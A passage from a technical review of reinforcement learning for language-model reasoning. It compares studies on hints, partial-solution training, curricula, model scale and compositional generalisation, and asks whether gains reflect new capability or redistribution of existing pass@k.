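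Nath and colleagues also try to prove that giving hints only after every plain attempt has failed is at least as good as always giving them. The proof in the June 2025 version of their paper doesn't work. By their own formulas, constant hints add a further gain on problems where some plain attempts succeed. Subtracting one total from the other gives

$$\text{selective} - \text{constant} = -\eta \sum \big(1-(1-p)^k\big)\,\tilde{A}_{\text{succ}}\, p$$

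where Ã_succ is the average advantage of hinted answers on those occasions. If hinted answers still beat the group average there, the difference is negative and constant hints come out ahead. The printed proof has a different expression in place of Ã_succ, but that expression is also zero or positive by assumption, so the result still has the wrong sign.

The claim therefore depends on the experiment, in which pass@1 fell from 51.0% to 41.0% when every prompt contained a hint. This is a large difference, but the experiment doesn't quite test the lemma, which assumes that the model also keeps making attempts without hints. A model that always trains with hints never practises the task it is tested on.

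### Starting from part of a solution

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the model the beginning of a human-written solution and asked it to continue. They chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once. They then ran GRPO on an equal mix of the original problems and the versions with openings, without an importance weight.

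The model has to learn to solve the original problems without the opening, and Qu and colleagues explain the transfer as a kind of stitching. Training with the opening teaches the model to finish from a promising halfway point, so without it the model only has to reach a similar point by itself. Its long answers help because they often restate and recheck the steps in the opening, and so resemble what the model might write alone. To test this explanation, the researchers told the model not to repeat or mention the opening. As they had predicted, it then solved more problems with openings but fewer without them.

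They also mixed in easy problems, which the base model solved about 30% of the time. The table gives scores on the hard training problems, always without openings at test time:

| Training problems | GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@16 | With openings, pass@1 | With openings, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 38.9% |
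| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Before training, pass@1 was 0.6% and pass@16 was 7.4%. Plain GRPO on the hard problems therefore produced most of the gain without any help, even though the model had failed each one 128 times. Openings added almost 10 points to pass@16. The model trained on these same problems, so some of these gains could be memorised answers, but openings also helped on new problems. When training used only hard problems, openings raised pass@1 on the 2025 HMMT competition from 31.0% to 37.8%.

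Imitating the full human solutions did much worse. It brought pass@16 on the hard problems to only 12.4% and lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people write up solutions and how the model reasons.

### How easy problems can crowd out hard ones

Without openings, adding 256 easy problems lowered pass@16 on the hard ones by 9 points. Qu and colleagues call this *ray interference*, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Updates from the easy problems raise the probability of approaches that work on them and lower the probability of unusual approaches that a hard problem may need.

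An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, shows this happening during an ordinary run. The share of problems the model couldn't solve in 16 attempts fell at first, then rose as the model began to solve other problems every time. After about 150 steps, it failed some problems that the base model could solve. Zhou describes a similar loss of rare solutions.

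To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained a model on just one hard problem and one easy one. The model took much longer to learn the hard problem when the easy one was unrelated than when it trained on the hard problem alone. An easy problem with similar wording slowed learning much less, although the two easy problems were about equally difficult for the model before training. This fits Prakash and Buvanesh's finding that easier problems help when they require the same method as the hard ones.

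Some of the damage in the larger mix may be due to dilution, since hard problems made up only about a fifth of it. But dilution should only slow learning, and in the equal mix the score on hard problems levelled off, while it kept rising in the run without easy problems. Adding 1,000 easy problems still raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 49.6% to 61.9%. Qu and colleagues also tried rewarding more varied text and rewarding pass@k directly, but neither made more of the hard problems solvable.

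### A few worked solutions before each round

Although imitating human solutions worked badly in these experiments, Cai and colleagues report large gains from imitating a small number of solutions by a teacher model. Their method, boundary-aware curriculum RL, first sorts the training problems into their five classes by how many attempts the model needs to solve them, averaged over three trials. The classes are Easy, Medium (2 to 8 attempts), Hard (9 to 32), Frontier (33 to 256) and Beyond (no success in 256 attempts).

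The teacher then writes solutions to 10 Frontier and 10 Beyond problems, chosen from those closest to the easier end of each class. The model learns to imitate these 20 solutions before it trains with ordinary GRPO on a selected range of classes. The researchers then sort the problems again, and repeat the whole cycle until they have done three rounds. (An appendix lists between 20 and 43 solutions per round, so some models saw more than the main text describes.)

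They tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Averaging their pass@256 scores over the three tests gives:

| Model | Before training | Plain RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

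On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The plain RLVR average included a loss of 15 points for Llama and a gain of 14 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, the curriculum was less than 3 points better than plain RLVR.

The starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved no AIME problem on its first attempt. Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 61.8% for the same model in thinking mode on three competitions that included both AIME sets. A short limit on answer length or a checker that missed correct answers could explain the low scores. Qu and colleagues warn that short limits make easy problems look unsolvable, and that models easily learn to solve them by shortening their reasoning. The teacher's instructions also required a boxed final answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish and present an answer.

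Cai and colleagues also count individual problems and find that, across the five models, 226 of 538 previously unsolved cases became solvable, while 38 solvable cases became unsolved. But they count 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, while its pass@256 scores correspond to only 53. They don't report results after imitating the teacher but before reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much each stage contributes.

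### Where the new information comes from

If a model learns to solve a problem that the base model failed on every attempt, it has gained a capability, wherever the help came from. But GPT-4o wrote Guide's hints from human solutions, people wrote the openings that Qu and colleagues used, and a teacher model wrote the solutions for the curriculum. These gains therefore show that a model can absorb outside knowledge and then work without it, but not that it can discover such knowledge through its own practice. Nobody could provide this kind of help for a problem that neither people nor a stronger model had solved.

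A model can also write its own hints if it knows the final answer, as Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, showed. Before training, the model explains why the known answer is correct and then reduces its explanation to a general hint. Training adds the hint only when every plain attempt fails, and leaves it out of one answer in each new group. They compared these hints with ones written by OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging accuracy over six benchmarks:

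| Model | GRPO | With the model's own hints | With o4-mini's hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.9% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 42.6% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 79.3% | 80.1% | 80.7% |

Hints the models wrote themselves produced 47% to 58% of the gain from hints written by o4-mini. They also raised pass@1024, which plain GRPO left unchanged. The best hints stated what knowledge a problem required without giving steps. Revealing the answer made training worse.

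Self-written hints need no worked solutions, but they use more information than ordinary RLVR, in which the model never sees the answer. The answers in this experiment came from DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers kept only those that matched o4-mini's most common answer, so even these hints relied on stronger models. *ExPO* similarly has the model explain a known answer to itself, and reports that expert solutions are often ineffective in reinforcement learning because the model would be unlikely to write them.

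Outside information can matter more when the model doesn't know enough about the subject. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to write programs in Q, a terse language for financial databases that reads from right to left. The model had already trained on Q code but solved none of the test problems. GRPO raised its success rate to 5.0%. The rate reached 26.3% when the researchers put two working programs for other problems into half of the training prompts, then gradually phased them out. Before this training, the examples had raised the model's success rate only to 0.4%, so most of the benefit came from training with them. Partial credit for passing some of the tests probably helped too.

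*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a model from an earlier training run as the guide. The researchers first train a base model with DAPO, then start a new run from the same base. For the first 60 steps of the new run, the guide helps with one answer in each group of 16 by replacing tokens that the new model chose confidently but to which the guide assigns low probability. The new run learns faster and scores higher than DAPO alone. No outside teacher is involved, so everything the guide adds to the base model comes from the checker's rewards. But the guide may help little on problems that the first run never learned to solve.

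## Which model sizes and training lengths have been tested

Most of the experiments described so far used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained them for a few hundred steps. Their results may not hold for larger models or longer runs. They also depend on k, the number of attempts the model gets during testing.

### Parameters, training compute and attempts

A larger model usually solves more problems before reinforcement learning starts, so fewer of its groups fail completely. *I-SDPO* (2026) tested a form of privileged self-distillation only on Qwen3-8B, and warns that stronger models might give different results for this reason. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of sizes in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, training Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B and Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B on mathematics.

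More training compute gives rare correct answers more chances to appear, but also gives the model more time to lose them. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the number of answers sampled in a run as

$$C = B \times n \times M$$

where B is the number of problems in each step, n the number of answers to each problem and M the number of steps. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success. Extra steps help differently, because they let the model build on solutions it found earlier in the run.

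The largest single run in this literature used 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8B model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried it out to see whether gains from more compute are predictable. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied the amount of pre-training as well, using small models that play chess. (They are not the group that studied mazes.)

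Raising k, the number of attempts per problem, changes which problems count as already solved but does not change the model. Yang and colleagues trained models to recall facts. On two further question sets, TriviaQA and PopQA, the trained models had a clear lead at up to 64 attempts, but it shrank as k approached 256.

### The tested ranges

The table lists the main studies. Where the last column gives average accuracy, the results can't separate capability gain from redistribution.

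| Study | Models | Training length | Largest k | Subjects | Capability gain measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B | 256 steps | 16 | maths, code, science | yes |
| Yue and colleagues | mainly Qwen2.5, 7B–32B | 450 steps in their own longest run | 1,024 | maths, code, images | yes |
| *What Outcome RL Buys* | 20 published models, 1.5B–32B | varies | 8 | physics, maths | yes |
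| ProRL | one 1.5B model | about 2,000 steps | varies | mixed reasoning | yes |
| Sun and colleagues | mainly Qwen3-4B | about 1,000 steps | 128 | programming puzzles | yes |
| Shen and colleagues | chess models, 20M–680M | 1,000–5,000 steps | 16 | chess | partly, through pass@16 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen and Llama, 4B–8B | varies | 128 | maths | partly, on problems the base model failed |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 0.5B–72B | over 50,000 problems | 1 | maths | average accuracy |
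| Khatri and colleagues | an 8B model and Llama 4 Scout | 7,400 and 7,100 steps | 1 | mainly maths | average accuracy |
| Kim and colleagues (RFT) | 1.5B and 3B | up to 8 answers per problem | 256 | maths | yes |
| Chaudhry (RFT) | Qwen3-4B | 300 GRPO steps for comparison | 64 | synthetic arithmetic | yes |
| Hübotter and colleagues (privileged) | Qwen3 and OLMo 3, 0.6B–8B | up to 5 hours on science and tool use | 2,750 | code, science, tool use | on nine hard problems |
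| Zhao and colleagues (privileged) | Qwen3, 1.7B–8B | about 100 steps | 1 | maths | average accuracy |
| Adhinarta and colleagues (privileged) | Qwen3 and OLMo 3, 7B–14B | 200 steps on code | 1 | code, science, maths | average accuracy |

Only Nath and colleagues measured capability gain in a model known to have more than 32 billion parameters. They tested one model family, trained it for 256 steps and used k = 16. *What Outcome RL Buys* covers models up to 32B, but only two are above 7B. ProRL and the chess study ran for longer, but with small models. Khatri and colleagues trained larger models for more than 7,000 steps, but their scaling curves show average accuracy, not capability gain.

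Steps are an imperfect measure of training length because the number of problems per step varies. Nath and colleagues' 256 steps covered about 262,000 problems, while ProRL's roughly 2,000 steps covered about 128,000, based on the batch size of 64 that Khatri and colleagues give. But ProRL had about eight times as many steps, which gave the model more chances to learn from solutions it had only recently become able to find.

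### Why larger models gain fewer problems

In Nath and colleagues' experiment, the larger models learned to solve fewer new problems, mainly because they had failed fewer before training. Models of every size learned to solve about a quarter of the problems they had initially failed, so the lower count isn't evidence of weaker learning. The problems that a stronger model still fails also tend to be harder, so learning to solve a quarter of them may require more progress.

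Tan and colleagues get around this by measuring the proportion of errors that training removes. Let L be a model's error rate on 500 held-out problems, N its number of parameters and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. They found that

$$\log L = -s(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad s(N) = \frac{s_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The slope s(N) describes how efficiently a model of size N learns, and E(N) sets its overall error level. The slope rises with model size towards a maximum and reaches half of that maximum when N equals the constant N₀. If a small model has a slope of 0.1 and an error rate of 60%, ten times as much compute multiplies its error rate by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, lowering it to 48%. The same increase in compute would lower the error rate of a larger model with a slope of 0.15 from 30% to 21%. The larger model's error rate falls by 9 points and the small model's by 12, even though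 the larger model learns more efficiently.

Slopes rose with model size in both families tested, but the increase slowed beyond 32B. With equal compute, the 32B Qwen model was ahead of the 72B one early in training because the smaller model could take more steps. The results don't show whether larger models learn more efficiently because they make better use of solutions they already have or because they find more new ones.

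Headroom also shrinks during training, so a long run on a fixed set of problems can stop improving because the problems have become too easy, even if the model has not reached its limit. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 MATH problems. Within 50 steps, the model was getting every sampled answer right on more than half of them. That share later settled at around 75%, leaving only about 3,000 problems that GRPO could still learn much from. The model got every sampled answer wrong on only about 5%.

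Xu and colleagues made harder problems by joining two existing ones, so that a number in one depends on the answer to the other. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 31.4% after training on the joined problems and 28.1% after training on the originals. For a 30B model, the figures were 39.7% and 29.2%. Size probably doesn't fully explain this larger difference, since the 30B model did unusually badly with the original problems, which took the 14B model to 37.5%.

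### Longer and wider training runs

Khatri and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and b is the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the 8B run closely predicted the next 50,000. Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 expert networks and uses about 17 billion parameters at a time, overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the 8B model's reinforcement learning compute.

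The ceiling A depends on how the training is done as well as on the base model. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it, perhaps partly because more answers finished within the limit. A plateau in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the base model can't improve further.

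Reaching a high accuracy also doesn't show that a model has learned to solve new problems. If the 8B model could already solve 80% of the held-out problems within 256 attempts before training, its average accuracy could have risen to 61% only because it solves those same problems more reliably. Ruling this out would require a comparison with the base model's pass@k.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing for capability gain. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours for many runs with three models, sampling up to 2,048 answers per problem in training. On problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, sampling more answers per problem raised the trained model's chance of solving them within four attempts. It also made the model less consistent and lowered its average accuracy. They report the results only as curves. Also, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to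 2.3%, which would give the model a 9% chance of success in four attempts without any learning.

Their runs also show that using compute for larger groups can reduce the losses that Yue et al. and Zhou described. On some problems, the success rate fell from 30–60% in the base model to near zero after training. With the same total number of sampled answers, groups of 128 produced more even progress than groups of 8. But on hard problems, groups of 512 did worse than smaller ones because they used up compute on problems the model still couldn't solve, which left less for further updates.

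The models in the chess study were pre-trained on human games, then trained on examples of written-out move sequences, and finally trained with GRPO on puzzles. Single-attempt accuracy kept rising during GRPO at every size. Pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, rose for the 20M model but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones, and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pre-training often raised pass@16 more than GRPO did.

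Shen and colleagues also looked at how training changed the probabilities of individual moves. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Shen and colleagues describe these correct moves as nearly absent before training, but many of them could still count as redistribution at k = 16.

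The changes weren't a uniform sharpening either. If GRPO had the same effect as Karan and Du's power sampling, a single exponent should describe the change in every position, but the best exponent varied widely between positions, and a single one fitted only moderately well. In a separate check with a 1B language model, more pre-training on mathematics led to better results after reinforcement learning, but the check measured only average accuracy.

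### Self-distillation methods in larger models

Self-distillation as a training method, whether with RFT or privileged information, has been tested only on models much smaller than the largest ones. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, but their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and Adhinarta and colleagues found no gain on new programming problems at 14 billion. A trend within such a narrow range is a poor basis for predicting results in models many times larger.

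Training length also matters, because a test that ends after 100 or 200 steps can miss a later collapse. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) includes a 1.7B model trained by privileged self-distillation without any reward for correct answers. After step 250, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13% to 2%, and its answers shrank to fewer than 300 tokens.

A related method, described in *MOPD* (2026), has worked in MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The model learns from its own answers with guidance from several teachers, which are versions of the same starting model after reinforcement learning in different subjects. This isn't self-distillation in any of the three senses, because the teachers have already learned something that the student hasn't. Their close relationship to the student still seems to help. In tests on a 30B model, training was stable with related teachers,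 but one version collapsed after about 18 steps when the teacher was a larger outside model.

### What new mathematical proofs can show

Developers have disclosed some figures on reinforcement learning compute for much larger models. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. These figures, all for models from 2025 or earlier, don't show which problems the models could solve before reinforcement learning.

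In October and November 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. The systems can't have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had written them before. Lucky guessing is a much smaller concern than on the AIME, since a checker can test every step of a formal proof, not just the final answer.

But a proof that is new to mathematicians is not necessarily a capability gain from reinforcement learning. Measuring that gain requires a comparison with the same model before that training. The model may have learned the ideas it needed in pre-training, and a search over many attempts may have found a rare combination of them. If a model produced a correct proof once in 100,000 attempts, a system that checked a million attempts would almost certainly find one, even without reinforcement learning. Working for a long time on one attempt can also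 help, because the model can test ideas and correct its mistakes.

Reinforcement learning may still have been essential, because it could have made each step reliable enough for a long proof to be correct, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step problem. To find out, a developer would have to test the model from before reinforcement learning with the same tools, working time and number of attempts. If that model failed, the developer would also have to check whether it lacked the necessary ideas or had stopped too soon.

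## How far the gains carry beyond the training problems

A model that learns to carry out solution steps more reliably can also use those steps on problems it never trained on. The gain depends partly on how much those problems differ from the training problems and partly on how often the base model could already solve them.

### Four distances

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built a mathematics benchmark to test how far training carries to harder versions of the training problems, to new combinations of skills, and to problems that need a new method. (DELTA's transfer tests use the same categories.) New problems of the same kind are closer to the training set than any of these. The examples below follow OMEGA's:

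| Distance | Training problem | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind | Count the five-letter words that use at most three c's, two a's and two t's | The same question with other letters |
| Harder version | The same | Longer words from a larger set of letters |
| New combination | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
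| New method | Count the five-letter words, as above | Count the ten-letter words that use at most nine each of a, b and c |

A model can solve the training problem in the first row by cases, adding the 40 words with three c's, the 60 with two and the 30 with one to get 130. Cases also work for the ten-letter problem, but there are a great many cases to count. Counting all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ten-letter words and subtracting the three that repeat a single letter throughout is much quicker. The combination problem is closer to the training problems. The model needs factoring from one skill and the idea of a common divisor from the other. The polynomials x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1.

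These distances describe how much a new problem differs from the training problems. Whether a gain is redistribution ("self-distillation" in Nath and colleagues' sense) or a capability gain depends on what the base model could already do. A gain on harder problems can therefore still be redistribution. For example, Chaudhry's GRPO models got better at hard problems after training only on easy ones, but the base model had already solved almost all the test problems within 64 attempts.

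If training only redistributed probability among outputs the base model could already produce, it could help at all four distances, as long as the base model sometimes succeeded. Gains should be common on new problems of the same kind and fade on harder versions as the base model's success rate approaches zero. Gains on new combinations and new methods should appear only where the base model already produces them occasionally. Gains on combinations that the base model fails to produce in hundreds of attempts are the hardest to explain by redistribution.

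### Little transfer from separate skills

Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems in each experiment. To see whether the gains carried over to harder problems, they trained on the two lowest difficulty levels and tested on the third. In logic puzzles, where the base model scored about 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the training levels and by 53 at the harder one. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training levels and by 8 at the harder one.

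The gains also disappeared as difficulty increased. On problems about greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%.

In the combination tests, the model practised two skills separately and was then tested on problems that needed both. It often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but most combined scores rose by about six points or less. Training on whole-number divisors and polynomial roots did not improve scores on problems that combined them. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and those gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a related one.

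Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where the test problems needed a new method. It rose by 10 points in one, but the model was still using the old method, which worked on the simplest variants. In another, the base model solved 70% of the matrix rank problems that needed a new method, but only 40% after training on ordinary rank problems. Training had apparently made the familiar method so likely that the model stopped using the one it needed.

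OMEGA's experiments were small, with 1,000 training problems and models of 7 billion parameters, so they can't show that longer training or larger models would fail too. Each training problem also needed only one skill, so the model never had to combine skills during training. In DELTA, a model of 4 billion parameters did learn to combine features it had practised separately, though in programming rather than mathematics.

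### Practising on pairs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether rewarding a model for combining functions helps its gains carry beyond the training problems. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes adjacent duplicate letters, turning "heass" into "heas", and another repeats the string several times. The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can't guess what they do.

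Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the individual functions. It answered problems with the definitions in view, and the researchers then trained it on its correct answers with the definitions removed. In the second stage it saw only the names. The researchers trained some copies on single functions and others on pairs, such as func_2 applied to the result of func_16. The test problems used functions that the second stage had left out:

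| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right. If it had applied one function after another, with a 90% chance of success each time, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs. It scored below 25%, which shows that it usually wasn't combining the functions. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the mistakes on three-function problems, more than half of this model's answers ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers did this, and most of the remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

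The model did worse on longer chains than its score on pairs would predict. It solved 64% of the two-function problems, as expected if it applied each function correctly 80% of the time. At that rate it would solve 51% of the three-function problems, but it solved only 27%. Some functions make the string longer, which may make later steps harder and explain part of the gap.

RFT here is "self-distillation" as Kim and colleagues use the term, and it failed even though the researchers repeated it with fresh answers from the latest model. In earlier experiments on ordinary mathematics, imitating fresh answers worked nearly as well as GRPO. Imitation may work less well on the string task because the model has to stop ignoring half of the problem, and GRPO trains directly against answers that ignore it.

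Many of these gains could be redistribution, since accuracy on three-function problems was already about 5% before reinforcement learning on pairs. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared the models with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On one- and two-function problems, the starting model caught up as attempts increased, which matches what Yue and colleagues had found on standard benchmarks. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, or about 64 of the 256 test problems. Lucky guesses are unlikely because the answer is an exact string. Redistribution alone can't explain the lead at 1,024 attempts, so these are capability gains on new combinations.

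The skill carried over to another task. Some copies of the model had learned basic puzzles from the number game Countdown, but had no reinforcement learning on them. Before reinforcement learning on string functions, such a model scored 17% on puzzles with three numbers. Training on single functions raised this to 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%. On puzzles with four numbers, the model that had practised pairs scored about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had never learned basic Countdown failed completely.

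### From pairs to longer mathematics problems

Xu and colleagues, who joined two MATH problems into one, also tested their models on problems made from three. They compared them with models that had trained on the original single problems, so the difference comes from practising pairs and not from reinforcement learning as a whole:

| Model | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
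| 4B | 40% | 69% |
| 8B | 46% | 74% |
| 14B | 70% | 80% |
| 30B | 58% | 78% |

The scores are average accuracy over eight answers, so they don't show whether a model gained a new capability or only became more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. All the comparison models already solved at least 40% of the triples, which suggests that training on pairs mostly made existing successes more frequent. The 30B comparison model was again unusually weak.

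Two control experiments with the 4B model help explain why connected pairs work. When the researchers placed two problems side by side without connecting them, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 24.8%. When they gave the model the number it would otherwise have had to work out from the first problem, accuracy was 28.0%. Single problems gave 28.1%, and an equal number of connected pairs gave 30.3%. The benefit therefore depends on the model having to find the intermediate result and use it. Only 0.43% of the answers they analysed reached the right final answer after getting the first part wrong, so checking the final answer also checks most of the first part.

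### Why the reward has to depend on the combination

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, offer a general explanation. Suppose a model makes a certain choice, such as passing one function's result to the next, in a share e of its answers. Let s₁ be its success rate when it makes the choice, s₀ its success rate when it doesn't, and p its overall success rate. Among successful answers, the share that contain the choice is higher than e by

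$$\frac{e(1-e)(s_1-s_0)}{p}$$

Suppose a model makes the choice 10% of the time, and succeeds 60% of the time with it and 10% without it. It then succeeds 15% of the time overall, and the choice appears in 40% of its successful answers. That is an increase of 30 points, so rewarding success makes the choice more common. The increase is zero if the model never makes the choice, or if the choice makes no difference to success. When a model practices skills separately, passing a result from one function to another makes no difference to success, because the model can solve every training problem without doing it.

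Kong and colleagues tested this with similar string functions. They took a model that had learned from worked examples with three functions and trained it for 300 steps with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of four functions rose from 4.8% to 14.8% after practice on single functions, and to 42.6% after practice on combinations of three. When both the worked examples and the reinforcement learning used only three-function problems, the model also learned to handle single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training (2026)* likewise reports that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills doesn't reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

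They also left a third of the functions out of reinforcement learning, although the model had already seen them in worked examples. Accuracy on problems that used those functions stayed lower, even though the model had practised combining the others. Adding the missing functions back on their own didn't help much with longer problems, but adding combinations that included them recovered much of the loss. This limits the general skill that Yuan and colleagues found, because a model may learn how to combine functions and still use a particular function badly in combinations it hasn't practised.

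### What a model has to know first

The other condition is that the model can already carry out the separate steps. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* with questions about invented people. One question asks for the job of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model must remember facts about the partner from training, so the question requires both reading new facts and recalling old ones.

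The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked solutions, either to questions that used one skill at a time or to questions that combined them. They then tested the models on combined questions, before any reinforcement learning:

| Training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unpractised relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
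| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

An appendix gives 8% instead of 18% for what seems to be the same test. Training the model to imitate solutions to combined questions worked well for familiar patterns but badly for questions with a relation it had never practised, such as "advisor".

At all three distances, GRPO on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned both skills separately. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less. Models that had learned from a small number of combined questions also improved much less, even though they started at about the same accuracy. A model's accuracy before reinforcement learning therefore poorly predicted how much it would improve.

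Cheng, Yin and colleagues also gave the models up to 512 attempts. A starting model that had learned from combined questions caught up with the trained model within 32 attempts, which suggests redistribution. One that had learned the skills separately was still behind after 512, which suggests some capability gain. More attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly, which would have helped the starting model close the gap.

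*Select and Improve (2026)* reports an experiment in which models practised problems that chain together three to five short calculations. Although the models could do each calculation, reinforcement learning improved their performance on these chains only if they had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. The paper describes this result as "in tension with" the string experiments.

The results may differ because of how often each model succeeded at the start. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, and their starting model must have solved some, because RFT had correct answers to imitate. The other experiment began with chains of at least three parts. If its model almost never linked the parts correctly, nearly every group of attempts would have failed. In that case, starting with pairs might have worked without any examples.

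### New methods made from old steps

Later work has made OMEGA's June 2025 results on new methods look less final. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time, so they could check every step. During reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the final answer, the model first became more reliable at the single rules, then began to merge several rules into one valid move and reuse these shortcuts on other problems. It solved new problems that the starting model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

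RFT improved the model early on but levelled off. It produced many moves that looked like shortcuts but broke the rules, whereas reinforcement learning concentrated on valid ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did better because it was more selective, not because it explored more.

Qwen3-4B showed a similar result on simplifying logical expressions. For example, a model can reduce "(A and B) or (A and not B)" to A by factoring out A and then dropping "B or not B", which is always true. A learned shortcut would go straight from the first expression to A, whatever A and B stand for. After GRPO, the model could find, within 16 attempts, valid shortened solutions that its starting version rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on one pattern that training had never required.

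The method is new in that the model almost never solved problems this way before, but every shortcut consists of steps it already knew. The line between a new combination and a new method is therefore less sharp than OMEGA's categories suggest. Subtracting three unwanted words from 59,049 also uses only familiar arithmetic. OMEGA had no training problem on which that approach helped, while practice on logical expressions rewarded most of the kinds of shortcut the model learned. Neither experiment shows a model inventing a method without useful parts from its earlier training.

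Some problem structures remain difficult even within the task a model was trained on. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and new arrangements of operations. But the models learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and stayed weak on those that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c − d)). One possible reason is that a model writes from left to right, so it must choose *a* before working out the rest. Average test accuracy could hide this weakness if few problems need that structure.

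### Effects on other abilities

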